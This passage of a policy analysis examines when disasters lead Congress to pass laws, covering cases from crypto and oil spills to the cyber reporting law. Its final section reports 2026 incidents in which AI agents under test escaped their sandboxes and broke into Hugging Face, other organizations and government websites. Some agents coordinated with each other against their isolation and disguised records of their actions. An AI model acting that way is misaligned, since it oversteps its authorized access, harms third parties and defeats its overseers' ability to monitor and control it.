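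A crypto bill of more than 600 pages failed in the Senate because of strong opposition from Democrats and community banks, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), a report by National Public Radio. Democrats wanted tighter limits on officials' crypto profits after Trump disclosed that he and his family had earned $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in a year. They also distrusted the Justice Department to enforce those limits against a sitting president. Community banks feared that a provision letting stablecoin companies pay interest would draw away their deposits. The Senate's roll calls show no second attempt through December 1, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a crypto market law before 2028 at only 27 percent after the vote.

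The two crypto bills got almost the same number of votes the first time, so the tally alone would not have predicted what came next. In 2025 the missing senators wanted a document they had mostly agreed to, while in 2026 they wanted different terms. If a frontier bill fails its first cloture vote, the holdouts' demands will be better evidence of its future than the margin.

### What the enacted bills had in common

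Both laws are narrow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals only with intimate images shared without consent, which platforms must remove within 48 hours of a valid request. The GENIUS Act covers one kind of digital currency. Each extra subject in a bill gives another group a reason to fight it. Banks, for example, fought the CLARITY Act over a single feature. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act split it into eleven bills, apparently for this reason.

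Both laws also had organized supporters who knew they stood to gain. Stablecoin companies wanted legal recognition for their product. The campaign for the TAKE IT DOWN Act included teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, and Melania Trump took up their cause. Organized support doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass, though. According to Frances, the crypto industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars campaigning for the CLARITY Act and still lost.

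Finally, neither law faced a serious fight over state law when it reached the Senate floor. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and the federal act left those laws alone. The GENIUS Act gave states a role. Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture* (2025) reproduces a summary that lists state-qualified companies among the permitted issuers.

Prediction markets provide a nearly controlled test of this last point. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, have sponsored two bills on the industry in the same Congress. The DEATH BETS Act would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths. The Prediction Markets Are Gambling Act would ban sports contracts and protect state gambling laws.

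The money and the legal fight over prediction markets center on sports. More than a dozen states have acted against Kalshi under their gambling laws, and The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC and the Justice Department have sued several states in return. Senators amended the DEATH BETS Act to keep it out of that dispute, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. The Senate then passed the bill by voice vote. The sports bill remains in the Senate Agriculture Committee.

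The comparison is not perfect. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*, calls the bill the first on the industry to pass either chamber. It also costs the industry very little. Most trading is in sports, CFTC rules already restrict most of the contracts the bill covers, and Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, had said in February that the company doesn't list markets directly tied to death. The bill is progress, but on a part of the problem where almost nobody was prepared to argue the other side.

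The Kids Online Safety Act has stalled despite broad support. It would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders. Civil-liberties groups argued that this would push platforms to remove lawful speech, and House leaders never brought the Senate-passed bill to a vote. In December 2025 House Republicans offered a version that dropped the reasonable-care requirement and overrode state laws, and parents' groups that had campaigned for the original opposed it. Comprehensive federal privacy bills have also stalled over whether to override state laws.

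The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern badly. It is fairly narrow, but its most likely organized beneficiaries are the developers, who want it mainly for preemption. Preemption gives the sponsors industry support but also causes a fight over state law, and dropping it, as Trahan has proposed, would remove much of both. The sponsors of the two 2025 laws did not face this choice. A frontier bill that set a federal floor and let states go further would instead need support from members who want its duties for their own sake.

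Limits on AI chip exports would be easier to pass. States do not run export controls, so Congress would not have to decide which state laws survive, and the Commerce Department already has a licensing system that Congress can adjust. The limits also fit in the annual defense bill, and their supporters are trying to add them to it. Provisions on prediction markets got into both chambers' defense bills in a similar way, mostly by covering only military personnel and others with access to secrets. Even this route can be slow. A cloture vote on the Senate's defense bill failed 50 to 46 in July, and the bill had received no further roll-call vote through December 1.

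### Policy windows

Base rates show how often bills pass, but not why Congress neglects a subject for years and then deals with it in a few weeks. Political scientists have two well-known explanations. John Kingdon set out the first in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington.

Kingdon describes three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that government ought to fix, often because of an accident or a striking statistic. In the second, specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone else pays attention. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes in the public mood, and turnover in office. A policy window is a short period when the three streams can come together. Someone still has to join them, and Kingdon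 calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They attach a proposal they already have to the problem of the moment. If they have no proposal ready, the window closes and attention moves elsewhere.

The DEATH BETS Act closely follows this pattern. Particular bets made the problem visible. Prosecutors accuse a soldier of using advance knowledge of a US operation in Venezuela to win more than $400,000. By August, Congress had seven proposals to choose from. On September 3, *Kalshi's Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* (Alfred, 2026) found that even rules the platforms supported had stalled. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and the Senate passed the bill about two weeks later. But the amendment on state disputes may have helped the bill pass as much as the election did, and Kingdon's account doesn't show which mattered more.

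If the theory holds for AI, the next law will look a lot like whatever draft is finished when a window opens, so current disputes over the text matter more than the committee calendar suggests. Sponsors who are still arguing about preemption when attention peaks may get nothing. Some windows come on a schedule, such as the start of a new Congress in January or the annual defense bill, while others depend on events that nobody can plan.

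### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the second account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in biology in which species change little for long periods and then change fast. They argue that Congress can attend to only a few large issues at a time, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of committees, agencies and companies. Such a group keeps control as long as the public views its subject favorably and outsiders have nowhere else to take their complaints.

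When that picture changes, critics look for other places to act, such as courts, state governments or rival committees. Each new place brings more attention, which draws in more critics, and policy that had barely moved for decades can change within a few years. Baumgartner and Jones traced this pattern in nuclear power. Press coverage grew more hostile, and more congressional committees took up the subject, well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

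*The Politics of Attention* (2005) found the same pattern in government spending. Most budget lines hardly changed from year to year, a few changed enormously, and moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict.

If this account holds for AI, Congress will probably do little and then a great deal at once, perhaps with several committees claiming the subject together, rather than add a reporting rule one year and an audit rule the next. Part of this process can already be seen in the state frontier laws, since critics who could not get a federal rule took their case to California, New York and Illinois. Whatever Congress enacts in such a burst would probably last, because attention moves on and new institutions gain defenders, so a badly written preemption clause might stay in force for decades.

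Neither theory can be used to predict a date. Kingdon sets no threshold for how alarming a problem must be or how ready a proposal, and an observer can be sure that a policy window was open only after a measure has passed. The CLARITY Act had a finished text, the president's support and a slot on the Senate floor, and it still failed. Baumgartner and Jones can predict that large changes will come more often than a gradual process would produce, but not in which year or on which subject, much as a seismologist can estimate how often a fault will produce a large earthquake. Their claim is a good reason to prepare for a law that passes suddenly, but it barely helps in choosing between 2027 and 2030.

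## Disasters that produced federal laws, and disasters that did not

Unpredictable policy windows often open with a disaster. John Kingdon called such a shock a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, later defined the term more strictly, as *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm a particular place or group of people or reveal a possible future harm to them, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time.

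Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. His definition leaves out slow harms. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not fit the definition. The pandemic had killed more than two million people by early 2021, but it had spread over months and experts had long expected a pandemic. By the same test, a poisoning planned with an AI model could be a focusing event, while a gradual loss of jobs to AI could not.

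### How a disaster becomes a statute

A disaster weakens the control that an industry and its allied committees usually have over a subject. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated a policy field, and that they could also bring new groups into the field. Afterwards, some groups tried to widen the issue and others tried to contain it. According to a student paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland expects reformers to gain because more attention produces more criticism of current policy, and the groups in power have little time to present the event favorably.

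Attention does not write a law, though. The cases below suggest that five things have to come together.

For a disaster to produce a federal law, people need to see who was hurt. A member of Congress can explain a vote more easily by pointing to a dead child or an oil-covered beach than by citing a statistic. Victims also make good witnesses at hearings.

For a disaster to produce a federal law, someone must plausibly be to blame. If investigators spend a year disputing the cause, attention may fade before Congress knows what to forbid. But DeLeo and colleagues add that officials who can call an event unforeseeable escape some of the blame themselves. That may make it easier for them to support a change.

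Existing law must have a gap that a new statute could fill. If prosecutors and regulators can already punish the conduct, opponents can say that Congress should let them do their jobs.

A draft bill must be ready, or nearly so, when a disaster happens, because settling the details of a complicated bill can take years and attention fades much sooner.

Finally, the draft needs either floor time or a must-pass bill to carry it.

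The table compares three disasters that led to major laws with three that did not. It counts days from the date the event happened or became public.

| Event | Harm | Bill before the event | What Congress enacted | Days to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elixir Sulfanilamide**, first reports October 11, 1937 | More than 100 deaths, many of them children | Yes, for several years | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 25, 1938 | 257 |
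| **Exxon Valdez**, March 24, 1989 | Almost 11 million gallons of oil spilled in Alaska | Yes, in some form since 1975 | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | 512 |
| **Colonial Pipeline**, May 7, 2021 | Fuel shortages after a ransomware attack | Work under way since an earlier hack | Cyber incident reporting law, March 15, 2022 | 312 |
| **Equifax**, disclosed September 7, 2017 | Theft of personal data on about 147 million people | Yes, stuck on state law | Only free credit freezes, May 24, 2018 | 259 |
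| **Deepwater Horizon**, April 20, 2010 | 11 deaths and months of oil in the Gulf of Mexico | No | No new liability law | None |
| **East Palestine**, February 3, 2023 | Toxic fire and evacuation; no deaths | No; senators wrote one afterwards | No rail safety law in that Congress | None |

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent 633 shipments around the country. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the bottles (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). With the help of local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240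 gallons.

Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Walter Campbell, the FDA commissioner, was already campaigning for a stronger law and publicized this gap.

Congress already had a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law. According to FDA's *Part II*, a short history on the agency's website, the bill had languished for five years. Ballentine writes that its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress was not acting on the bill. In her account, the deaths hastened its passage.

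The deaths also led Congress to add a section on new drugs, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a drug was safe before they sold it. This became one of the most important parts of the act. A disaster can therefore make a pending bill stricter as well as speed its passage. After a catastrophe, members of Congress might want a frontier AI bill built on transparency and audits to require approval before release.

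### Exxon Valdez

Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, describes the oil spill bills he had sponsored since 1975 in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). They would have made spillers pay for cleanup and damage up to a limit, with a fund financed by the oil industry covering the rest. His committee approved a version in every Congress, the House passed one in five of them, and the Senate passed its own versions twice. None became law, mainly because the House and Senate could not agree on whether federal rules should displace state liability laws and state cleanup funds.

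Jones also tried most of the ways around the deadlock, but the two chambers still disagreed about the oil provisions. He got them into the 1980 bill that became Superfund, the law on cleaning up toxic waste, and tried again with Superfund in 1985 and with budget bills in 1986 and 1987. Negotiators removed them each time.

On March 16, 1989, Jones introduced H.R. 1465. Eight days later the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound. The House passed the bill by 375 to 5 in November, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by the federal ocean agency NOAA. More spills kept attention on the issue. Three ships spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in Galveston Bay within two days in June 1989, and a tanker released 5.1 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico a year later. This fits research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, which finds that a single event seldom opens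 a policy window and repeated experience more often does.

Preemption remained the hardest question even after the spill. In June 1989, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to override state liability laws. A year later the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the House had rejected the override, and that George Mitchell, the Senate Democratic leader, was fighting a House provision to apply two international treaties because he thought they were meant as another way to override state law. The final act left state laws in force, and both chambers approved it unanimously.

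The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is the closest precedent for the dispute between Trahan and Obernolte, and it favors a federal floor that states can exceed. Alaska had just suffered a costly spill, which made it awkward for Congress to tell coastal states that they could not make polluters pay more. An AI disaster would probably have a similar effect, especially if it hurt people in a state with strict rules of its own. But this is only one case, and the oil industry had less to fear from 50 different liability laws than a software company that sells the same product everywhere.

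### Colonial Pipeline and the cyber reporting law

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries a large share of the fuel used on the East Coast, shut its pipeline after criminals encrypted some of its computers and demanded a ransom. Drivers lined up for gasoline across the Southeast. The federal government had relied mostly on companies to report such attacks voluntarily.

Congress had already seen the same gap after another hack. In December 2020 the security company FireEye, later renamed Mandiant, revealed that hackers had broken into its systems. Its disclosure led investigators to a much wider campaign that used software from the company SolarWinds. As The Hill pointed out, no law had required FireEye to tell the government. Rapid7's *New US Law to Require Cyber Incident Reports* (2022), a post by a security company, says Congress developed the legislation after SolarWinds and credits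 Russia's war in Ukraine with some of its late momentum. Its account of those origins does not mention the pipeline. The Colonial Pipeline attack was visible to the public, but it was one of several causes of the law.

The bill failed in 2021 before passing later. The House included an incident-reporting mandate in its version of the annual defense bill that September, but negotiators removed it in December. The Record's *Democrats accuse GOP of scuttling incident reporting in massive defense bill* reports that a Senate aide blamed Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader. Senator Rick Scott of Florida had wanted to require only owners of critical infrastructure to report ransom payments. His spokesman said negotiators had agreed to his change the night before. Two House Democrats said the disagreement lasted past the deadline. The House then approved the defense bill without the mandate,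 363 to 70.

Three months later Congress put a narrower version into a government spending bill. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, explains that the December text would have covered almost every organization with a federal contract, including most universities. The March text covered only critical infrastructure, such as energy, transportation and finance. Russia had invaded Ukraine 19 days before President Biden signed the bill, and officials feared attacks on American networks.

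The sponsors had to attach their proposal to a second bill and cover fewer organizations, but they did not have to start again in a new Congress. If the pipeline attack had happened a year later, the December failure would have come in the last weeks of the Congress, and the proposal would have expired.

### Disasters that fell short

Hackers got into Equifax, a credit bureau, which keeps records of people's borrowing, through a software flaw the company had failed to fix. The breach had many victims, and the company was clearly at fault. But most victims could not tell whether anyone had misused their data, and almost nobody could trace a particular fraud to the breach. The harm was so spread out that it produced few individual stories.

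The lack of an agreed draft mattered more. Members of Congress had introduced bills on data breaches for over a decade without agreeing on whether a federal rule should replace the laws that 48 states already had. A banking bill that Trump signed in May 2018 gave them a chance to pass new rules, but it included only one change that everyone could accept, letting people freeze their credit records for free. Officials could also act under existing law, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and the states.

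Part of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Three days later, responders deliberately burned vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical, from five of its tank cars, and pictures showed a column of black smoke over the town. On March 1, less than four weeks after the accident, Ohio's two senators, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, and JD Vance, a Republican, introduced a rail safety bill with colleagues from both parties. A Senate committee approved it 16 to 11 in May, but it never reached the floor.

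The bill did not pass, despite visible harm, an obvious target for blame and sponsors from both parties. The senators wrote it after the accident, so they had to argue over its contents while attention was fading. Rail companies and many Republicans objected to its mandates, including a rule that trains carry at least two crew members. The natural way to pass it was to attach it to the renewal of the law that funds transportation programs, but that law was not due to expire until September 2026.

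The 2010 Gulf oil spill is a useful comparison with Exxon Valdez because the industry and part of the law were the same. *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern 2010) compared the two that August, while the Senate was considering a bill to remove the $75 million limit on damages. Some Democrats from oil-producing states had joined Republicans in opposing it because they feared unlimited liability would put smaller drilling companies out of business. People who had worked on the 1990 law told Mulkern that Congress had become more polarized, and that members in 1989 had more than a year before an election, while members in 2010 had three months. The Senate never passed the bill.

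Duncan Smith, who had been Republican chief counsel of the committee where the 1990 law began, told Mulkern that Congress was determined to respond to the Gulf spill and predicted, "They'll get it done." He was wrong, which suggests that even experts cannot easily tell during a crisis whether it will produce a law.

DeLeo and colleagues mention that school shootings, despite having many victims and taking up a great deal of Congress's time, do not often change policy either, though for a different reason. When people are already divided on a subject, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's. If members came to see AI safety as a partisan issue, a disaster might harden their positions.

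### How far the pattern can be trusted

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls the claim that regulation follows tragedy commonplace. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article about the law, gives three examples: contamination at Love Canal in New York led to Superfund, a gas leak in Bhopal, India, led to a law on chemical emergencies, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill led to the oil act. Each example is sound, but the list cannot show how often disasters lead to laws because it includes only disasters that did.

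Oil spills allow a rough check on how often disasters lead to federal laws. Large spills in 1967 and 1969 led to a law in 1970. A tanker wreck off Nantucket in 1976, a much larger one off France in 1978 and a well blowout off Mexico in 1979 did not lead Congress to pass the comprehensive bill that Jones had ready, although it did create a fund for offshore drilling spills in 1978. The Exxon Valdez spill led to a comprehensive law in 1990, but the Gulf spill of 2010 did not lead Congress to raise the liability limit. Two of these four waves of spills therefore produced a major law. Four is a tiny sample, and two of the three spills in the late 1970s happened in other countries' waters. Still, about half is a much lower success rate than the list of successes suggests.

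Disasters can also compete for Congress's attention. Jones blames Love Canal and other toxic waste scandals for diverting Congress from oil spills to hazardous waste in the late 1970s. Oil spill victims waited another ten years for a federal law.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the disasters. Congress might have passed the 1938 act a year or two later anyway, since the main disputes were over. If so, the deaths changed only the date and the drug provisions. The oil bill is stronger evidence that a disaster can get a law passed, because the bill had failed for 14 years and the dispute over preemption was still blocking it when the ship ran aground. The cyber law is the weakest evidence of the three, because three different shocks within 15 months all added pressure to pass it.

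The timing of a disaster within a Congress explains little. All three successful cases began in the first year of a two-year Congress, when a bill has the most time to pass. But so did Equifax and East Palestine. With an early start, sponsors still need to reach an agreement.

The 2022 gun safety law is an exception to the rule that a draft must be ready. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Senators from both parties negotiated a bill, and President Biden signed it 32 days after the shooting. The law was modest, with tighter background checks on buyers under 21 and money for mental health and school safety. It also followed years of similar attacks and failed negotiations, so the senators knew which proposals could get 60 votes, and that knowledge may matter more than a finished draft.

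Birkland (2018) is drawn to the idea that events clarify a problem and so hasten a solution, but thinks it needs careful examination. The five conditions are best used as a checklist when a disaster happens, not as a formula, because people identified most of them by studying cases whose outcomes they already knew.

### The kind of law a crisis yields

Laws passed after disasters tend to address the last disaster. After a tanker accident, the 1990 oil act made tankers switch to double hulls over time, but the next major American spill came from a drilling rig in the Gulf. The act had limited damages for offshore rigs to $75 million, a small fraction of what that spill cost. Although Congress drafted the bill in a crisis, it was still subject to ordinary bargaining. President George H.W. Bush had threatened to veto it unless it limited liability, according to Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute,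 whom Mulkern interviewed.

The 1938 act required proof that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. CEI, a group that campaigns against regulation, notes in *Dying for Regulatory Reform* that the next major change came only after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. CEI treats these laws as exaggerated responses. Ballentine, by contrast, credits the drug section of the 1938 act with protecting the United States from a thalidomide disaster on the scale of Germany's. Her example is stronger because a section written in response to one poison helped against a very different drug 25 years later. A law prompted by one product can protect people from others if it regulates a step that every product must pass through, such as approval before sale.

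The cyber law is narrower. It requires companies to report a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, but it does not require them to improve their security. A reporting requirement is easier to pass because it costs companies less and does not force Congress to decide what good security is. A frontier AI law written in a hurry might well be similar, requiring companies to report incidents but giving regulators no power to stop a model. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters do even less and only send more money to existing programs.

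Even a law that Congress passes quickly can take years to have an effect. The oil act gave the Coast Guard two years to write rules for companies' spill response plans, and Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* calculated that the first ship with an approved plan would probably not sail until August 1993. The cyber law has been slower. The law firm Sidley's *Congress Passes Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* explains that companies' duties under the law begin only on a date set by a final rule. The agency in charge had 24 months to propose the rule and another 18 to finish it. It missed the final deadline, and SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The rule had gone to the White House for review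 by October 1, 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected it to take effect in early 2027, more than five years after the pipeline attack.

If a serious AI disaster happened in mid-January 2027 and Congress took as long to respond as it did with the three successful laws, a law would be signed between late September 2027 and June 2028. That range assumes that Congress passes a law, and it does not include the time before companies would have to comply. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for rules on safety plans is much shorter than the 42 months that Congress allowed for the cyber rule. But the act relies on an office that does not yet exist, and even an existing agency missed the cyber deadline.

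## The AI incidents of 2026 and how Congress responded

The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than the disasters that led to the drug law of 1938 and the oil spill law of 1990. Several companies disclosed that models under test had entered other organizations' computers, but none reported a death or an injury. By December 4, members of Congress had sent letters, opened an investigation and held a Senate hearing, but neither chamber had voted on a frontier AI oversight bill.

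### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some of its product safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. From July 11 they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. Most of them already had the correct answers, and the attack did not improve their scores.

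Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose AI was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. More than 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Some agents disguised records of their actions, though the researchers described this as small-scale.

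Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several early signs of trouble and failed to act on them. One of its teams noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how much the agents were communicating.

The agents reached limited internal data at Hugging Face and some of its credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models it hosts. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement on July 28 to add that the models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face later confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a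 Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News.

### Other companies and government websites

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta also disclosed that agents had left a test environment and hacked another organization.

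On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had targeted US government websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that they had reached data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both agencies publish large amounts of data, so access alone does not show that the agents saw anything confidential. The attempt to hack the Education Department's website is harder to excuse, whether or not it worked.

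The highest count of incidents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16. SGGP reports that OpenAI had told his investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations, and that in some cases agents had reached employees' personal data. Bonta's complaint also mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large developer faces the same risks.

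### Letters, investigations and a hearing

Congress first responded informally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a meeting planned in late July with Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Two weeks later, 51 House Democrats signed letters that asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain the break-ins and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

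State officials were already using legal powers. A group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's Brenna Bird, sent OpenAI a letter in August. Bird said the company had "badly managed" a security test. Alabama then opened a formal investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Senator Hawley, who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, opened his own investigation on September 9 and sent Altman a letter requesting documents by October 1. He accused OpenAI of continuing the tests despite knowing that its agents were misbehaving. The outside researchers could not determine whether this was true, because they looked mainly at July 7 to 13 and did not review OpenAI's own inquiry. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked Altman to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess OpenAI's models, according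 to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On September 15, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged Speaker Johnson and Jeffries to take up AI legislation. The group included Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu and Jacobs, who sponsor competing bills. They called the incidents "warning shots" and objected to relying on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Johnson then canceled that Thursday's votes, starting the recess through the midterm elections a day early.

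Republican leaders had already rejected the idea. Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. The next day Trump called the fears about AI a hoax. He also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

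Hawley's subcommittee held its "Rogue AI" hearing on September 30. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said existing laws might already offer some remedies. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

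An FTC official confirmed on the same day that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the July incident did not start it, though it may have widened the inquiry or sped it up.

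### After the election

On November 18, Congress received one warning about AI and two of its members issued another. The warning to Congress came from the Government Accountability Office, which published the results of covert tests in which its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce plans for terrorist attacks in the United States. The office said the details were not new and many were available online, but that the chatbots had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had asked for the report, will chair the Homeland Security Committee from January. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks.

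Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the White House the same day. They warned that AI was finding software weaknesses faster than defenders could respond, and they listed rogue AI disrupting banking services among recent incidents. The letter followed a week of outages at Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase and in US air travel. But the country's top homeland security official blamed the outages on aging computers, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The public may find it hard to tell an AI attack from an ordinary breakdown, which would make it harder to assign blame after a real attack.

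The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus followed on November 19. Its founders said the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had "underscored the need" for Congress to understand the risks, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. The caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members of Congress when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. These briefings would give Congress its own account of an incident within days, but only if a company or a victim has disclosed the incident.

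### What changed in the bills

The incidents affected the bills' reporting rules more than any other part, though the idea of reporting AI incidents was older. Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June, before the Hugging Face attack. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity and, in the gravest cases, give the department 48 hours to notify congressional leaders, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A model's attempt to escape human oversight or resist shutdown would count as dangerous activity even if it hurt nobody.

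This is near-miss reporting, in which companies report events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation regulators have long collected such reports because near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule also predates the break-in, since the June draft already contained one.

Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting. The timing suggests she may be responding to the break-ins, although her party's victory also freed her to ask for more. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI kept about two-thirds of its known cases from the public, a strong argument for making reports compulsory. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and a power to halt dangerous models, according to Lau and colleagues.

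### Why no law has followed

It is too early to call the response a failure. The three successful laws in the previous section took between 257 and 512 days from the event to the president's signature. The same intervals from July 21 would end between early April and mid-December 2027. The House also spent much of the autumn in recess, and any unfinished bill must start again in January, so even a Congress that wanted to act would have had little chance to pass a law before then.

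Still, three explanations for the lack of a law predict different things about 2027.

The first is that nobody was hurt. A focusing event doesn't require deaths. Birkland's definition includes events that reveal a possible future harm, and the Colonial Pipeline attack killed nobody, but it left drivers waiting in line for gasoline. In 2026 the known victims were mostly companies and agencies, and the public did not learn of many of the cases until California sued. The Equifax breach is a closer match because it also had a clear culprit and harm that few people could see. Congress responded to that breach with little more than free credit freezes.

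The second explanation is that pressure is building and one more shock would push Congress to act. The research that DeLeo and colleagues cite supports this, because it shows that repeated events open policy windows more often than single ones. The cyber reporting law also followed three shocks in 15 months. Only Democrats signed the August letters, but Republicans joined the September letter and the November caucus. However, signing a letter or joining a caucus commits a member to very little, and the Republican share hardly changed between the September letter (three in ten) and the November caucus (seven in 26). Repeated incidents could even reduce the pressure. If companies disclose a break-in every few weeks, voters and members may come to see break-ins as routine, as they now see thefts of personal data.

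Steps by companies and the White House may also have eased the pressure for a law. OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development, and it paused training of its latest models in late September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). A voluntary White House accord followed. In November, OpenAI agreed to give researchers from four outside organizations, including METR, access to its internal systems, though Inc. Russia notes that the company can still withhold some material. These steps fit Johnson's view that AI rules should come from a partnership with industry, but they do not seem to have satisfied anyone who was already asking for a law. Their main effect was probably to give leaders who opposed a law a reason to wait.

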